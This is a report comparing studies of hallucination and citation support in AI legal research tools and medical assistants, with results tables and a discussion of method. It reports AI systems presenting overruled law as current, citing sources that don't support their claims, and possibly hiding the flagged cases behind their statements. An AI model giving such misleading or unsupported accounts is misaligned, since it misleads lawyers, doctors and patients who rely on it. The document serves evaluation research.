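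Suppose a lawyer asks about California law and the retriever returns a Texas case. If the generator summarizes the case accurately and cites it, the answer is grounded in the computer science sense but misgrounded in the legal sense. If the retriever misses *Obergefell* but the generator still cites it correctly from its training, the answer is grounded only in the legal sense.

When a vendor reports that 95% of its answers are grounded, it could mean that the retrieved text supports them, as in computer science, or that valid legal authority does. Software can check the first by comparing each answer with the retrieved text. Checking the second takes much more work, because someone has to establish which court decided the case, whether the decision binds the court in question and whether it is still good law.

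### The results

The last column leaves out incomplete answers and gives the hallucinated share of the rest.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 63% | 17% | 46% |
| GPT-4 without retrieval | 49% | 8% | 43% | 47% |

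Lexis+ AI did best by a clear margin. Ask Practical Law AI had the same 17% hallucination rate, but mainly because it rarely gave a full answer. When it did, nearly half of its answers contained a hallucination, about the same proportion as for GPT-4. A hallucination rate is therefore hard to interpret without the refusal rate.

Westlaw hallucinated less often than GPT-4 but gave fewer accurate answers, although the difference in accuracy is small enough that it could be due to chance. With 202 questions, the margin of error is about five percentage points for Lexis+ AI's hallucination rate and between six and seven for Westlaw's.

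Part of Westlaw's problem may be the length of its answers, which averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI. One false statement makes the whole answer count as a hallucination, so a longer answer has more chances to fail. Leaving out incomplete answers, 79% of Lexis+ AI's answers had no hallucination. If every word carried the same risk, about 69% of answers of Westlaw's length would have none (0.79 to the power 350/219). Westlaw's actual figure was 56%, so by this rough estimate length explains less than half of the gap.

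A longer answer may also contain more useful law, which these rules don't reward. But it takes longer to check, because a careful lawyer has to verify each statement and citation.

### Three errors that a faithfulness score might miss

Magesh and colleagues didn't calculate faithfulness, and they couldn't see exactly which passages each product gave its generator. Their examples still indicate fairly well which errors a faithfulness score would have detected.

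In the first error, from a trial run before the main test, Lexis+ AI gave the "undue burden" test from *Casey*, the overruled abortion decision, as current law. It cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that no court has overturned, and LexisNexis's citation checker showed a positive symbol beside it. The answer came from that opinion's description of *Casey*. Because the cited text supported it, the answer's faithfulness score would probably have been 1.0.

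Ask Practical Law AI made the same mistake in the main test. It cited three of the company's articles, all of which discuss the overruling. A careful automated judge would have rejected the claim if the retrieved passages included that discussion, but accepted it if they contained only a description of the old test. The same legal error could therefore receive the best or the worst possible score, depending on where the software split an article.

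The second error came when Lexis+ AI was asked for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten. It named *Luther v. Locke*, a real decision that another judge had written in a Virginia federal court. Only one later case outside the decision's own history had cited it. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the query and the decision had similar embeddings because the plaintiff was called William Luther and the short order uses the word "judge" nine times.

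A faithfulness score would have caught part of this error. The answer makes about seven claims, and the passage presumably supports five of them: the citation, the court, the date, the plaintiff's appeal and its failure. It doesn't support the claims that Wilgarten wrote the opinion or that the opinion is notable. Faithfulness would be 5/7, or 0.71, for an answer that is useless to the person who asked. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on both test questions about Wilgarten, while GPT-4 got both right without any documents. Retrieval seems to have made things worse here, perhaps because it gave the generator a real case to attach the name to.

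In the third error, Westlaw attributed a party's position to the court. The court in *Bragg v. Linden Research* had described an announcement in which the defendant, Linden, recognized players' full intellectual property rights in content they created in its online virtual world, Second Life. Westlaw reported that the court itself had recognized those rights. In another answer, Westlaw reported that an appeals court had found part of the US Code unconstitutional, when the court had rejected the defendant's argument that it was.

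An automated judge should reject both claims if the passage makes clear who is speaking. But court opinions often set out a party's argument over several paragraphs, and a passage from the middle may not include "the defendant contends". Even if the automated judge rejects a false claim, a 350-word answer with 19 other supported claims would still score 0.95, although a lawyer who repeated the false claim in court would be misrepresenting the law.

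Magesh and colleagues rejected automated grading for similar reasons. They didn't think language models could reliably distinguish a court's holding, the part that binds later courts, from its other remarks. And in many cases, an answer was wrong because of a later case or a change in the law that the cited document didn't mention. Better models may overcome the first problem, but the second will remain as long as the grading model sees only the answer and the retrieved text.

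Westlaw also sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without naming the case, which left no citation to check. Magesh and colleagues suggest that the software may write the statement first, add citations afterwards and leave out any case that Westlaw has marked with a red flag. This would hide the source of the claims most likely to be false. Since the overruled case is among the search results, the statement could still count as faithful to those results.

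The causes of error differed between the products. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations and 20% of Westlaw's. Reasoning errors, where the generator had useful sources but misread them, contributed to 28% of Lexis+ AI's and 61% of Westlaw's. Faithfulness scores are better at detecting misreadings than wrong sources, so they would probably have caught a larger share of Westlaw's errors than of Lexis+ AI's and exaggerated Lexis+ AI's lead.

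### The dispute with the vendors

The first version of the study, in May 2024, included Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. LawSites (2024), a legal technology news site, reported criticism that this was an unfair comparison, because it set LexisNexis's general research product against a database of practice guides. One question in the study asked why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, although she had joined the majority. Ask Practical Law AI accepted the premise and, according to Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial*, explained her dissent by her views on international copyright. Greg Lambert of the law firm Jackson Walker asked Westlaw's product the same question and got the right answer.

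Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, told LawSites that they had asked three times for access to the Westlaw product without success. Emily Colbert of Thomson Reuters replied that Ask Practical Law AI was not meant for researching cases and statutes and was designed to decline such questions. She added that the company had pointed the researchers to the right product and given them access in the days before publication. The researchers say they got access after the first release.

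The objection was reasonable, and the researchers added the Westlaw product within weeks. Westlaw gave about twice as many accurate answers as Ask Practical Law AI (42% against 20%), but it also hallucinated about twice as often.

Mike Dahn of Thomson Reuters then objected to the questions. He wrote that the company's own tests showed about 90% accuracy on the kinds of questions customers ask, with two lawyers grading each answer and a third settling disagreements. He suggested that the study's higher error rate came partly from types of question the company rarely or never sees.

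The study's detailed counts don't strongly support this explanation. The false-premise and factual-recall questions are the least like ordinary research, but they account for only 10 of Westlaw's 66 hallucinations. Without them, Westlaw's hallucination rate rises from 33% to 37% and Lexis+ AI's from 17% to 19%. Some of the remaining questions are also unusual, such as ten that begin with an irrelevant legal definition, so Dahn may be partly right. His post doesn't include the company's questions or its definition of accuracy, so outsiders can't check the 90% figure.

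Jeffrey Pfeifer of LexisNexis told LawSites that the researchers had used a broader definition of hallucination and that the company's own analysis showed a much lower rate. He also said that an upgrade in late April had fixed many of the problems. LexisNexis promises hallucination-free linked citations, and by "linked" it means that the user can click the citation to open the document. The promise can therefore be true even when the document doesn't support the claim, as with *Reynolds*, but a lawyer could easily take it to mean more. LexisNexis (2024) also quoted the study in its promotion, including the finding that Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated more than twice as often as Lexis+ AI when it answered.

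### The Vals AI comparison with lawyers

Later tests have used different products, questions and grading rules. For *VLAIR* (2025), a report by the benchmarking company Vals AI, law firms contributed 200 questions typical of private practice, with reference answers. In July 2025, Vals AI put the questions to ChatGPT and three legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Lawyers at a US firm answered the same questions without generative AI. At least two other lawyers or law librarians graded each answer without knowing who or what had written it.

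The overall score combines three marks:

overall = 0.5 × accuracy + 0.4 × authoritativeness + 0.1 × appropriateness

Authoritativeness measures the quality of the citations, and appropriateness measures whether a lawyer could send the answer to a colleague or client unchanged. Overall, the AI products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, the legal products scored between 78% and 81%, and ChatGPT scored 80%. The legal products did better than ChatGPT on authoritativeness, by an average of six points.

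Graders gave each answer up to three points, with two for a correct conclusion that came with minor errors or omissions, so an accuracy score of 80% is the share of possible points earned, not the share of answers that were right. A product would score 80% if four-fifths of its answers were perfect and the rest earned no points, or if two-fifths were perfect and the rest had minor flaws. Under Magesh and colleagues' rules, an answer would count as a hallucination if any of those flaws was a false statement. Comparing the 80% score with the 17% to 33% hallucination rates therefore can't show whether legal products have improved.

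The treatment of outdated law also differs. An answer that cites superseded law can still receive two of the three points for authoritativeness. If it presents the old rule as current, it should get zero for accuracy, but with those two points and full marks for appropriateness, it would score 37% overall. Magesh and colleagues would count the same answer as a hallucination.

Vals AI was stricter about omissions, and this seems to have hurt the lawyers. One question was whether the Federal Trade Commission has authority over nonprofit organizations. The lawyers gave the basic rule and one case but didn't explain the exceptions, and scored 18%. The AI products gave longer answers and scored between 80% and 100%. But on a question about unlicensed brokers in California, the lawyers scored 100% because they recognized that it was about securities, while some of the AI products answered as if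 it were about real estate.

Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that all the market leaders were absent from the benchmark. Vals AI tests a product only with the vendor's consent, and vendors can withdraw before publication, so a company that expects a poor result can stay out. Vals AI also discloses that at least one participant is its customer. Blind grading is a good safeguard against bias in the scores, but it can't correct for which products took part.

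### A test of fifty-state surveys

In *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026), Afane, Hariri and colleagues at Stanford, including Ho, did test newer tools from Westlaw and LexisNexis, though on a narrower task. Each company sells an AI tool that surveys the law of all 50 states on a given topic. The researchers asked these tools 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance. The answer key came from tables that lawyers at the US Department of Labor compile each year.

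The researchers also tested STARA, a statute search tool that some of them had helped develop. Precision and recall here are based on "yes" answers instead of passages.

| Tool | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI Jurisdictional Surveys | 58% | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Lexis+ AI (Protégé) | 64% | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| STARA | 83% | 0.76 | 0.87 |

The two commercial tools have similar accuracy but make opposite errors. Westlaw found most of the provisions but also reported many that don't exist. For example, it answered that Alaska can deduct overpaid food stamps from unemployment benefits, and cited unrelated sections of the law. Lexis+ AI missed Alabama, which does have such a law. A lawyer can catch a falsely reported provision by reading the cited sections, but can't tell from the answer that a state is missing.

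The 58% is worse than it looks, because a tool that answered "no" to every question would make as many errors as Westlaw did. That tool would get every question wrong whose correct answer was "yes". Westlaw's precision was 0.50, so it gave as many wrong "yes" answers as right ones. Its wrong "yes" answers and the provisions it missed therefore add up to the same number of errors.

However, the answer key was incomplete. When Afane and colleagues checked STARA's apparent errors, they found that the department's lawyers had missed some provisions, including self-employment programs for unemployed people in five states. Correcting the key raised STARA's accuracy to 92%. The researchers made this correction only for STARA, so some of the answers counted as false alarms for Westlaw may also have been right. Westlaw's tool accepts only 300 characters per question, compared with 5,000 for LexisNexis,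 so the researchers had to cut the background information they gave it. The commercial tools' true scores may therefore be somewhat higher, but nobody has calculated them.

### Do newer models invent fewer cases?

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, tested eight ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, rather than legal products. They used 92 drafting tasks and checked more than 8,000 case citations. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case didn't exist or its name didn't match the reference. They didn't count misgrounded citations, which cite a real case for something it doesn't support.

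The share of citations that were invented or mismatched fell from around 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.23% with a version of GPT-4o from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. A document usually has several citations. If errors are independent, a document with ten citations has a 12% chance of containing at least one invented or mismatched case at the GPT-4o rate and a 49% chance at the GPT-5.1 rate. Liu and colleagues also found that newer models cite more cases per document, and less famous ones, which take longer to check. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.1, but the rise is a good reason not to assume that a legal product becomes more reliable whenever its vendor switches to a newer model.

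The table sets the four tests side by side.

| Test | What it tested | What counted against an answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magesh and colleagues | Three legal products, spring 2024 | Any false statement or misgrounded citation | 17% to 33% of answers |
| Vals AI | Three legal products and ChatGPT, July 2025 | Errors and omissions, with partial credit | 78% to 81% of accuracy points |
| Afane and colleagues | Two commercial survey tools, published March 2026 | Disagreement with a government table | 36% and 42% of answers wrong |
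| Liu and colleagues | Eight ChatGPT models | Invented or mismatched cases only | 1.23% to about 25% of citations |

None of the later tests repeats the 2024 questions on the current versions of Lexis+ AI or Westlaw's research assistant, so they can't show how far those products' hallucination rates have changed. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a review of research on legal AI, similarly argues that evaluations in the field appear slowly while the products change quickly, and that each evaluation measures a different task.

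### Errors that reached the courts

Court records provide some evidence about newer products, but not an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI and got right. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. When the total was a little over 400, Afane and colleagues noted that most of the reported incidents came from consumer chatbots rather than legal research products.

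At least one case involves a current product. In *U.S. v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a federal appeals court criticized a lawyer for a brief he had prepared with CoCounsel, Westlaw's newer assistant. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) quotes the court's opinion. The authorities in the brief were real, so a search for invented cases would have missed its false quotations and misleading arguments. The lawyer had left the checking to his staff.

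## Do the sources cited in medical answers support them?

Magesh and colleagues graded legal citations by hand. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a tool called SourceCheckup to automate a narrower check of medical citations. The tool checks whether the cited page contains the information in the answer. Daniel Ho worked on both studies.

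Researchers asked seven language models 800 medical questions and checked 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers contained at least one statement that none of the cited sources supported. For GPT-4o with web search, nearly half the answers had this problem, and about 30% of individual statements had no support. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4o with several newer models.

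### How SourceCheckup works

The details of the method come from an earlier version of the study with five models and 1,200 questions, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024). The researchers took 400 web pages each from the Mayo Clinic's pages for patients, UpToDate, a reference work for doctors, and r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where the public can ask doctors questions. GPT-4 wrote one question from each page. Each model then had to give a short answer and list its sources as web links.

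Next, GPT-4 split every answer into statements. One answer said that 28.4% of men and 1.2% of women with a certain genetic makeup develop disease from iron overload. GPT-4 turned this into two statements, so a source that gives only the figure for men supports one but not the other. A doctor checked 330 statements from 72 questions and found all of them in the original answers, along with six that GPT-4 had missed.

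The software downloaded the text of every link that worked. GPT-4 then checked, one pair at a time, whether each source contained the information needed to support each statement, so an answer with three statements and two sources required six verdicts. A statement passed if at least one source supported it. GPT-4's verdicts matched the majority view of three doctors 88% of the time.

statement-level support = statements that at least one cited source supports / all statements

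response-level support = answers in which every statement has support / all answers

The matching rule is generous, because a statement passes if any source cited in the answer supports it. Wu and colleagues didn't try to match sources to individual statements, since some models put a footnote after each statement and others list their links at the end. A statement about diabetes that cites a page on asthma therefore passes if a diabetes page cited elsewhere in the answer supports it, although a reader who opens the asthma page will find no support for it there.

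The table gives the 2024 results. Only the first model searched the web. The other four produced their links from what they had learned in training.

| Model | Links that worked | Statements supported | Answers fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with web search | 99% | 69% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 69% | 42% | 23% |
| Claude 2.1 | 62% | 25% | 14% |
| Mistral Medium | 54% | 22% | 12% |
| Gemini Pro | 41% | 14% | 8% |

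Retrieval nearly eliminated broken links and raised support considerably, but 31% of statements were still unsupported. Much of that may come from answers with no sources, since GPT-4 with web search cited nothing in over 20% of its answers, even though the prompt asked for sources. If those answers were of average length and all their statements counted as unsupported, they would account for about 20 of the 31 percentage points, and only about 13% of statements in the other answers would have lacked support. Readers can easily see when a citation is missing, so it would be better to count missing citations separately from citations that don't support the statement.

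GPT-4 with web search gave fully supported answers to nearly 80% of the questions based on Mayo Clinic pages but only about 30% of those from Reddit. GPT-4 wrote each Mayo Clinic question from a page, so a single page can often answer it. The Reddit questions are more open-ended, need several sources and may start from a mistaken premise. They are also probably closer to what patients ask.

### Existence, relevance and support

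A real source may be irrelevant to the statement it is cited for, or relevant but not support it. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024), by four of the SourceCheckup researchers, gives two examples. GPT-4 with web search recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, an older kind that sends current through the patient in one direction. It cited a real source on defibrillators, but the source covered only biphasic ones, which send current in both directions and need less energy. In another answer, GPT-4 wrote that the criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to everyone and cited an article that, according to the researchers, had concluded the opposite.

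Many tests of medical citations check only whether the source exists. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), which compares a new system for rare diseases with existing language models on 36 clinical scenarios, shows how little this can reveal. When prompted to cite its sources, Claude Opus 4.6 gave 577 record numbers from PubMed, the US government's index of medical papers. Of these, 34 did not exist, 455 belonged to real but unrelated papers and 88 belonged to relevant ones. Claude would score 94% for existence and 15% for relevance. PubMed numbers its records roughly in sequence, so most invented numbers of the right length will belong to a real paper.

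Checks of authors, titles and dates have a similar limit. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, a test on orthopedic guidelines, 49% of citations had entirely correct details. The researchers call this an upper bound on reliability because they didn't check whether the papers supported the recommendations. But they also counted small typographical errors as failures, even though a citation with a misspelled title may still lead the reader to the right paper.

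A link can also lead to a page that isn't the cited source but still contains the cited information. Reviewers in *Prompt matters*, a test of chatbots on a urological condition, had a category for such links.

A yes-or-no score also treats a source that contradicts the statement the same as one that doesn't mention it. Gupta, Demner-Fushman and colleagues, in *Overview of TREC 2025 Biomedical Generative Retrieval (BioGen) Track*, describe a contest between research teams in which experts sorted papers into five groups: supporting, partially supporting, contradicting, neutral and irrelevant. In one task, systems had to find papers that supported a given sentence and papers that contradicted it. One of the stronger entries had an F1 score of 67% for supporting papers and 14% for contradicting ones, measured against an automated judge's verdicts. An assistant that finds supporting evidence much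 more easily than contrary evidence could give a well-cited but one-sided answer when the research is divided.

A source may support a statement but still be the wrong one for the patient. *When fluency outpaces provenance* therefore addresses whether the source is adequate for the user's situation, considering its date, the people studied and the type of study. SourceCheckup and most of the newer tests don't measure this.

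### Citations from newer models

Unsupported citations were still common when several teams tested newer models in 2026. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), three models that search for evidence on open biomedical questions gave 4,649 citations to real papers. An automated judge classed 37% of the papers as fully supporting the claim, 47% as partly supporting it and 16% as the wrong paper. A second judge put the share of wrong papers at 11%.

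*VERICITE* (Ma, Chu and Fuhr, 2026) gave four models 500 biomedical questions with PubMed abstracts. With three or five abstracts per question, between 27% and 41% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to, and retrieving more abstracts lowered the share. With the gold documents instead, the answers improved but the citations hardly did. Retrieval can't explain most of the bad citations in that case, so the generator must often have attached the wrong source or written more than the source contained.

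These percentages are worse than GPT-4's 69% from 2024, but they were calculated differently. Suppose an answer has five statements, each with two citations, only one of which supports it. SourceCheckup would score the answer 100% because every statement has some support, while Ma and colleagues' method would score it 50% because half the citations don't support their statements. Abstracts also contain less text than full web pages, so there is less to check each statement against.

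A test by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, shows most clearly how much the amount of text matters. The researchers wanted to know whether a busy clinician could verify an answer without opening another document. They work at Johns Hopkins University and had a grant from one of its research centers. They gave fourteen models 222 questions that GPT-4o mini had written from four US guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, along with the same retrieved sections of those guidelines. The models had to support each claim with a word-for-word quotation.

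Software first checked that each quotation appeared in the cited section. An automated judge then read the question, the claim and its quotations, but not the rest of the guideline, and decided whether the quotations supported every detail of the claim. Finally, the judge searched the full sections for the details missing from the quotations. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Claims with an exact quotation | Quotation fully supports the claim | Support found in quotation or full sections |
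|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99% | 78% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98% | 76% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 74% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98% | 37% | 85% |
| Kimi K3 | 98% | 33% | 88% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36% | 13% | 29% |

Claude Opus 5 copied every quotation accurately, but the quoted words fully supported only 37% of its claims. In one answer, it advised talking to a pregnant woman about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from the twelfth week to reduce her risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The quotation supported the drug, the dose and the purpose but didn't mention the twelfth week. Additions like this were by far the most common fault. Less often, a model stated a recommendation more strongly than the guideline did or extended it to more patients.

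For the same answers from Claude Opus 5, support is 37% if the judge reads only the quotations and 85% if it can also search the sections they came from. The higher figure better indicates whether the model invented things, while the lower one indicates whether a doctor can confirm the claim just by reading the quotations, which was their purpose. Developers can start improving the lower figure by changing the prompt. When Zhang and colleagues explicitly told the models to quote support for every point, most did better, although a gap remained.

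Among the top models, size and price were poor guides to performance. GPT-5 mini did slightly better than GPT-5.4 and more than twice as well as Claude Opus 5. Claude did worse partly because it wrote longer sentences, with more details to support, but it also trailed GPT-5.4 on sentences of similar length. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models. The test was easier than real use because the researchers knew that the guidelines contained the answers.

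### Supported but wrong, unsupported but right

Wu and colleagues chose to measure whether sources support a statement rather than whether it is true. They argue that doctors can disagree about what is true, and that a good citation at least lets readers judge for themselves. A true statement therefore fails if its citation is poor. The defibrillator answer is probably an example, since 360 joules was the standard dose for monophasic machines. The test also passes false statements when the source contains the same error, just as the outdated methotrexate dose passed the faithfulness check. Wu and colleagues point out that a model could get a perfect score by copying out its sources, and they recommend using the score alongside measures of answer quality.

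In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) at Northwestern University measured both for Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results. Over three days in September 2026, they entered 3,611 questions into Google from HealthBench, a set of health conversations from OpenAI with grading criteria written by doctors. An overview appeared for 96% of the questions.

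An open-source classifier found that the cited pages supported 47% of the statements that had citations. The classifier was stricter than human checkers, and correcting for this raised the estimate to 57%, plus or minus about 12 percentage points. When a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, the overview included an instruction to keep the child awake, which appeared on none of the cited pages.

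Those percentages leave out nearly 5,000 factual statements for which Google cited no source. With those included, only about 40% of factual statements had a citation that supported them. Overviews with no sources were also more common for the riskiest questions (18%) than for the least risky (6%), though the difference was smaller among short questions.

GPT-4.1 then graded each overview against the doctors' criteria. Support and accuracy were practically uncorrelated (0.01). Overviews without sources scored about as well on accuracy and completeness as those with them. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Google's model may answer mostly from its training, or write the answer first and look for sources afterwards. Magesh and colleagues suspected something similar of Westlaw.

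The result is weaker evidence than it looks because 89% of the accuracy points the overviews lost were for missing content and only 11% were for errors. A support check, like faithfulness, ignores omissions, so there is little reason to expect the two scores to match. Mistakes by the two automated graders would also hide a weak relationship, and there was a very slight one among short questions (0.06). To find out whether unsupported statements are more often false, someone would have to grade the same statements for both support and truth.

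### Tools sold to clinicians

US doctors ask OpenEvidence, a retrieval-augmented assistant for clinicians, more than a million questions a day. Its citations are almost always real. *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties* (Lotan, Omar and colleagues, 2026) examined all 4,979 citations in its answers to 150 prompts and couldn't confirm that any was fabricated. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, reviewers could verify all 47 of OpenEvidence's citations but only 5 of ChatGPT-4o's 33, mainly because ChatGPT usually named a guideline without enough detail to look it up. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a review of eleven studies, found no problem with invented references, although accuracy varied in complex cases.

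Lotan and colleagues say they didn't check whether the references support OpenEvidence's claims. Checking would take a lot of work, since the answers averaged 33 citations each. SourceCheckup's method could automate much of this if the software had access to the full papers.

Other researchers have asked clinicians to rate the answers. In *Promise or Precaution*, eleven clinicians in six countries rated 88% of OpenEvidence's answers as completely or almost entirely accurate, but gave lower ratings for argument and evidence (75%). These ratings are a useful measure of overall quality, but a clinician can rate an answer highly without opening any of its sources.

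The largest comparison, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), has the same limitation. In it, 149 US doctors compared answers from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro without knowing which was which. The 620 main questions came from real OpenEvidence users. OpenEvidence ran the survey and paid the doctors, but the researchers had no affiliation with the company and did the analysis themselves. Only 1.2% of the doctors OpenEvidence emailed completed the survey.

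OpenEvidence came first on all five qualities that the doctors judged, including accuracy. An earlier study in *Nature Medicine* had found general-purpose models better on several measures. Its graders were 12 doctors from one institution, and its questions came from a hospital-style ChatGPT service instead of OpenEvidence. According to JMIR, a publisher of digital health journals, OpenEvidence accused that study's researchers of an undisclosed conflict of interest, saying they had asked for access to its software to build a competing product.

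Feng and colleagues had doctors compare answers on five qualities, including which answer had more authoritative sources and which was easier to verify. In the main analysis, the doctors saw the answers without their citations, so they must have judged source quality by the text alone, which sometimes names a guideline. OpenEvidence still won on source quality, and the share of comparisons it won exceeded the share it lost by 39 percentage points. A smaller group who did see the citations preferred OpenEvidence by 59 points. But doctors typically spent about two minutes on each pair of answers, which is hardly enough time to read both and look up their sources. When two doctors judged the same pair, they agreed little more than chance would predict on which answer was easier to verify.

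## What do medical answers leave out when they rely on retrieval?

A citation check can't detect omissions. To find them, someone first has to decide what the answer should have included. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) traced nearly 2,000 required facts from the document collection to the finished answers. They first posted the study in November 2025 and have since added tests of newer models.

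The researchers, led from Yale, collected 800 answers by putting 200 medical questions to GPT-4o and to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, with and without retrieved passages. Newer models have since replaced both. Eighteen medical students and doctors made 80,482 judgments about the passages, citations and answers. The doctors who graded the answers didn't know which model had written them or whether it had used retrieval.

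### Must-have statements

Kim and colleagues call the required facts must-have statements. The term comes from *K-QA* (Manes, Ronn and colleagues, 2024), a test built on questions from patients of K Health, an online medical service. Doctors at the company wrote answers to 201 of the questions. A second group of doctors split each answer into single statements and labelled each one must-have or nice-to-have. Must-have statements are those an answer needs to be medically adequate, such as a drug's contraindications. Nice-to-have statements are useful but optional, such as another condition that the drug may help. Of the 1,589 statements, 892 were must-haves.

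completeness = must-have statements that the answer contains / all must-have statements

Manes and colleagues call this score comprehensiveness. It measures the share of a reference answer's claims that an assistant includes, without penalizing it for leaving out background.

Splitting an answer into statements takes care when treatments are alternatives. For high blood pressure in a patient with diabetes, one doctor recommended either an ACE inhibitor or an ARB, two kinds of drug that patients shouldn't take together. If each drug were its own must-have statement, an answer that recommended both would score best. The doctors therefore wrote a single statement that the treatment includes one or the other but not both.

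Writing the 201 answers took about 400 hours and cost about $26,000, or roughly $130 per question. Sorting the statements by importance took about another 20 hours, so a team that already has expert answers can add importance labels with little extra work.

Kim and colleagues took 100 of their questions from K-QA and the other 100 from MedBullets, a set of practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. MedBullets has expert explanations but no must-have labels, so GPT-4o split the explanations into statements and chose the essential ones. A medical student labeled the statements for seven questions and agreed with GPT-4o on 81% of the statements.

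K-QA has only four or five must-have statements per question, so GPT-4o probably chose about three-quarters of the study's 1,924 must-have statements. Because exam explanations are meant to teach, some of the facts GPT-4o chose may go beyond what a doctor would insist on in an answer.

### From 16 passages to a few citations

The document collection included PubMed, medical textbooks, clinical guidelines and Wikipedia. Kim and colleagues surveyed 35 published medical systems and chose components that many of them shared. For each question, the retriever returned 16 passages, and the medical students compared every passage with every must-have statement. A passage counted as relevant if it fully or partly supported at least one statement.

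Three measures describe the first k passages in the list:

Precision@k = relevant passages among the first k / k

Miss@k = questions with no relevant passage among the first k / all questions

Coverage@k = must-have statements that at least one of the first k passages supports / all must-have statements

The researchers calculated precision and coverage for each question and then averaged them. The two can differ widely. Suppose a question about starting methotrexate has five must-have statements: the dose, folic acid, the blood count, the liver test and the pregnancy warning. The retriever returns three passages that give the dose and one that describes the drug's history. Precision@4 is 0.75, but Coverage@4 is 0.2 because the three useful passages all support the same fact, and the question doesn't count as a miss.

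| | Patient questions | Exam questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision@16 | 28.1% | 15.5% | 21.8% |
| Miss@16 | 25% | 37% | 31% |
| Coverage@16 | 53.6% | 27.8% | 40.7% |

On average, only about 3.5 of the 16 retrieved passages were relevant, and for nearly a third of the questions none were. Retrieving more passages raised coverage slowly and lowered precision.

Kim and colleagues explain that a medical answer often depends on facts that don't resemble the question, such as the finding that distinguishes one disease from another. A retriever that ranks passages by similarity tends to return text on the right topic that lacks those facts. This may be why the exam questions, which describe a patient and ask for a diagnosis or treatment, had the lower coverage.

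The precision figure is somewhat harsh, since a passage that supports only a nice-to-have statement counts as irrelevant. The coverage figure is more worrying, because the 16 passages together lacked nearly 60% of the facts an adequate answer needed.

The models lost more evidence when they chose what to cite. GPT-4o cited 48.5% of the relevant passages it received, and Llama cited 27.4%. For each model, fewer than half of the retrieved passages it cited were relevant. Out of every 100 must-have statements, the retrieved passages supported about 41, the passages GPT-4o cited supported about 31, and the passages Llama cited supported about 22.

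A citation can be irrelevant in this study and still be accurate. Kim and colleagues tested whether a source contains something the answer needed, while SourceCheckup tests whether it supports the answer's statements. A passage on the history of methotrexate could support a statement in the answer without containing anything the answer needed.

Although both models were given 16 retrieved passages, 11.1% of GPT-4o's references and 34.5% of Llama's matched none of them. The researchers searched for a sample of these unmatched references and couldn't confirm the existence of 13% of GPT-4o's and 77% of Llama's. If the sample is typical, about a quarter of all of Llama's references were unverifiable, compared with less than 2% of GPT-4o's.

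### The same models with and without retrieval

Retrieval made the answers slightly worse on every measure. The table gives the change in percentage points when the models received the 16 passages.

| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with no false statement | −6.0 | −1.0 |
| Statements that were true | −1.6 | −1.9 |
| Answers with every must-have statement | −2.5 | −2.0 |
| Must-have statements included | −0.3 | −5.3 |

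The share of GPT-4o's answers with no false statements fell from 68% to 62%. The share of individual statements that were true fell much less, because the answers averaged about 20 checked statements each.

The six points amount to 12 answers out of 200, and the experts agreed only moderately on factuality (0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement). The result is therefore better evidence that ordinary retrieval failed to help than that it did harm.

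To find where facts went missing, Kim and colleagues sorted the must-have statements by what happened to their evidence. They then compared how many of the same statements each model included with and without retrieval, giving half credit for partial mentions.

| Evidence for the statement | GPT-4o, without | GPT-4o, with | Llama, without | Llama, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved and cited | 63.7% | 66.8% | 51.9% | 57.1% |
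| Retrieved but not cited | 63.2% | 58.8% | 52.0% | 50.7% |
| Not retrieved | 58.1% | 56.4% | 46.7% | 39.4% |

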